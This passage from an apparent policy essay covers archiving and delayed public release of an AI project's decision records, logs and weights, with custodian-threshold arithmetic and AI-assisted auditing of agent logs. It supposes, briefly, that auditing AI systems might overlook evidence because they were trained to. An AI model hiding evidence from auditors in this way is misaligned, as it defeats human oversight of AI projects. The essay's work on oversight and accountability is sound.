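| Model instructions | When the inspector confirms that the model has been retired, or after 3 years if that is sooner | The same seven | Inspector, before first use | Wording that would help people attack a model still in use |
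| Activity logs | Summaries after 6 months; full logs after 5 years | An outside store that the project can add to but not edit | Technical auditors, continuously | Passwords, personal information and dangerous details |
| Weights | No release date; the project keeps them for at least 10 years | The project, under outside inspection | Evaluators, who run the model on site | Not applicable |

The minutes have two release dates because protection for the speakers needs to last longer than secrecy about the strategy. The later date follows the Federal Reserve's five-year lag, the only lag whose effect on candour has been well studied. Keeping the model weights for ten years gives investigators five years after the later release to rerun a disputed test.

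Suppose the leaders in the opening case meet on 1 March 2028. They cannot let the model begin its research until they file a decision record, and the project publishes the record's hash that evening. The objector sends her own note to the custodians. Within a week the inspector compares the record with the access logs, sees that the safety team had two weeks with the model instead of two months, and asks the board whether it knew. On 1 September 2029 the public learns what the leaders decided, why, and that one of them objected. The full argument, with names, becomes public on 1 March 2033.

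### A leader who wants to cancel the release

By 2030 the leader may be powerful enough to try to stop the later release. With a single custodian, he has to bribe or frighten one institution, whereas under the schedule he has to stop four of the seven custodians. If his chance with each is 30%, and the outcomes are independent, his chance of stopping at least four is about 13%.

This changes the deterrence condition somewhat. In the earlier case, a leader has an 80% chance of winning power and the release lag is five years. If winning would certainly let him cancel the release, the rule deters him only if his gain is less than 6% of what he stands to lose. A single custodian whom he has a 30% chance of stopping raises that limit to 24%, and seven custodians raise it to 29%. Most of the benefit comes from taking the archive out of his control, and less from dividing the key.

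Dividing the key among seven custodians does not always add protection. If a leader has a 50% chance of stopping each custodian, he also has a 50% chance of stopping four of them, and if his chance with each is higher than that, seven custodians are easier to defeat than one. A leader who controlled the police could threaten all seven if they were in the same country, so some should be abroad, where no single government can reach them all. Because no arrangement of keys can recover reasons he never wrote down, he would do better to leave them out of the decision record from the start.

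### A government that classifies the archive

A government could declare the whole archive secret and threaten custodians with prosecution. Custodians at home would probably obey, but those abroad might not. A government that feared this would forbid the project to send anything to custodians abroad, and it would have a reasonable argument for doing so if the files described weapons or intelligence sources.

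The project can give officials less excuse for closing the minutes by storing dangerous details separately from the start. It would help more to agree the release schedule with the government before there is anything to hide, preferably in a statute that lets officials classify passages but not whole series of records. A later legislature could still repeal the statute.

If the government classifies everything anyway, the public loses access to the records but keeps the list of hashes. Journalists and legislators would still know how many records existed and when the project made them. When the files were eventually opened, readers could use the hashes to check that nobody had altered them. This would be of some use to historians, but it would do little to discipline leaders who have the government's support.

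### An archive too large to read

Suppose the project runs 10,000 AI agents and each writes 100,000 words a day. Together they produce a billion words a day, or about six gigabytes of plain text, which is cheap to store. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so keeping up would take more than 8,000 readers. People could not read all the logs as they accumulated, or redact them by hand five years later.

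Readers would need to be able to trace each decision to the work that followed. If every job carries the number of the decision record that authorised it, a historian can start with the record of the leaders' decision to let the model do their research and find the jobs that resulted. Interim auditors could use the same numbers to look for jobs that nobody had authorised.

AI systems would have to do most of the searching and redaction. If the project supplied them, they might share its blind spots, or overlook evidence because someone had trained them to, so the custodians should use systems from several developers and have people check random samples of the results. Automated redaction will still miss some private messages. The custodians could limit the harm by opening the logs in a supervised reading room instead of publishing them in bulk, but whoever ran the room would then decide who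 could search the logs.
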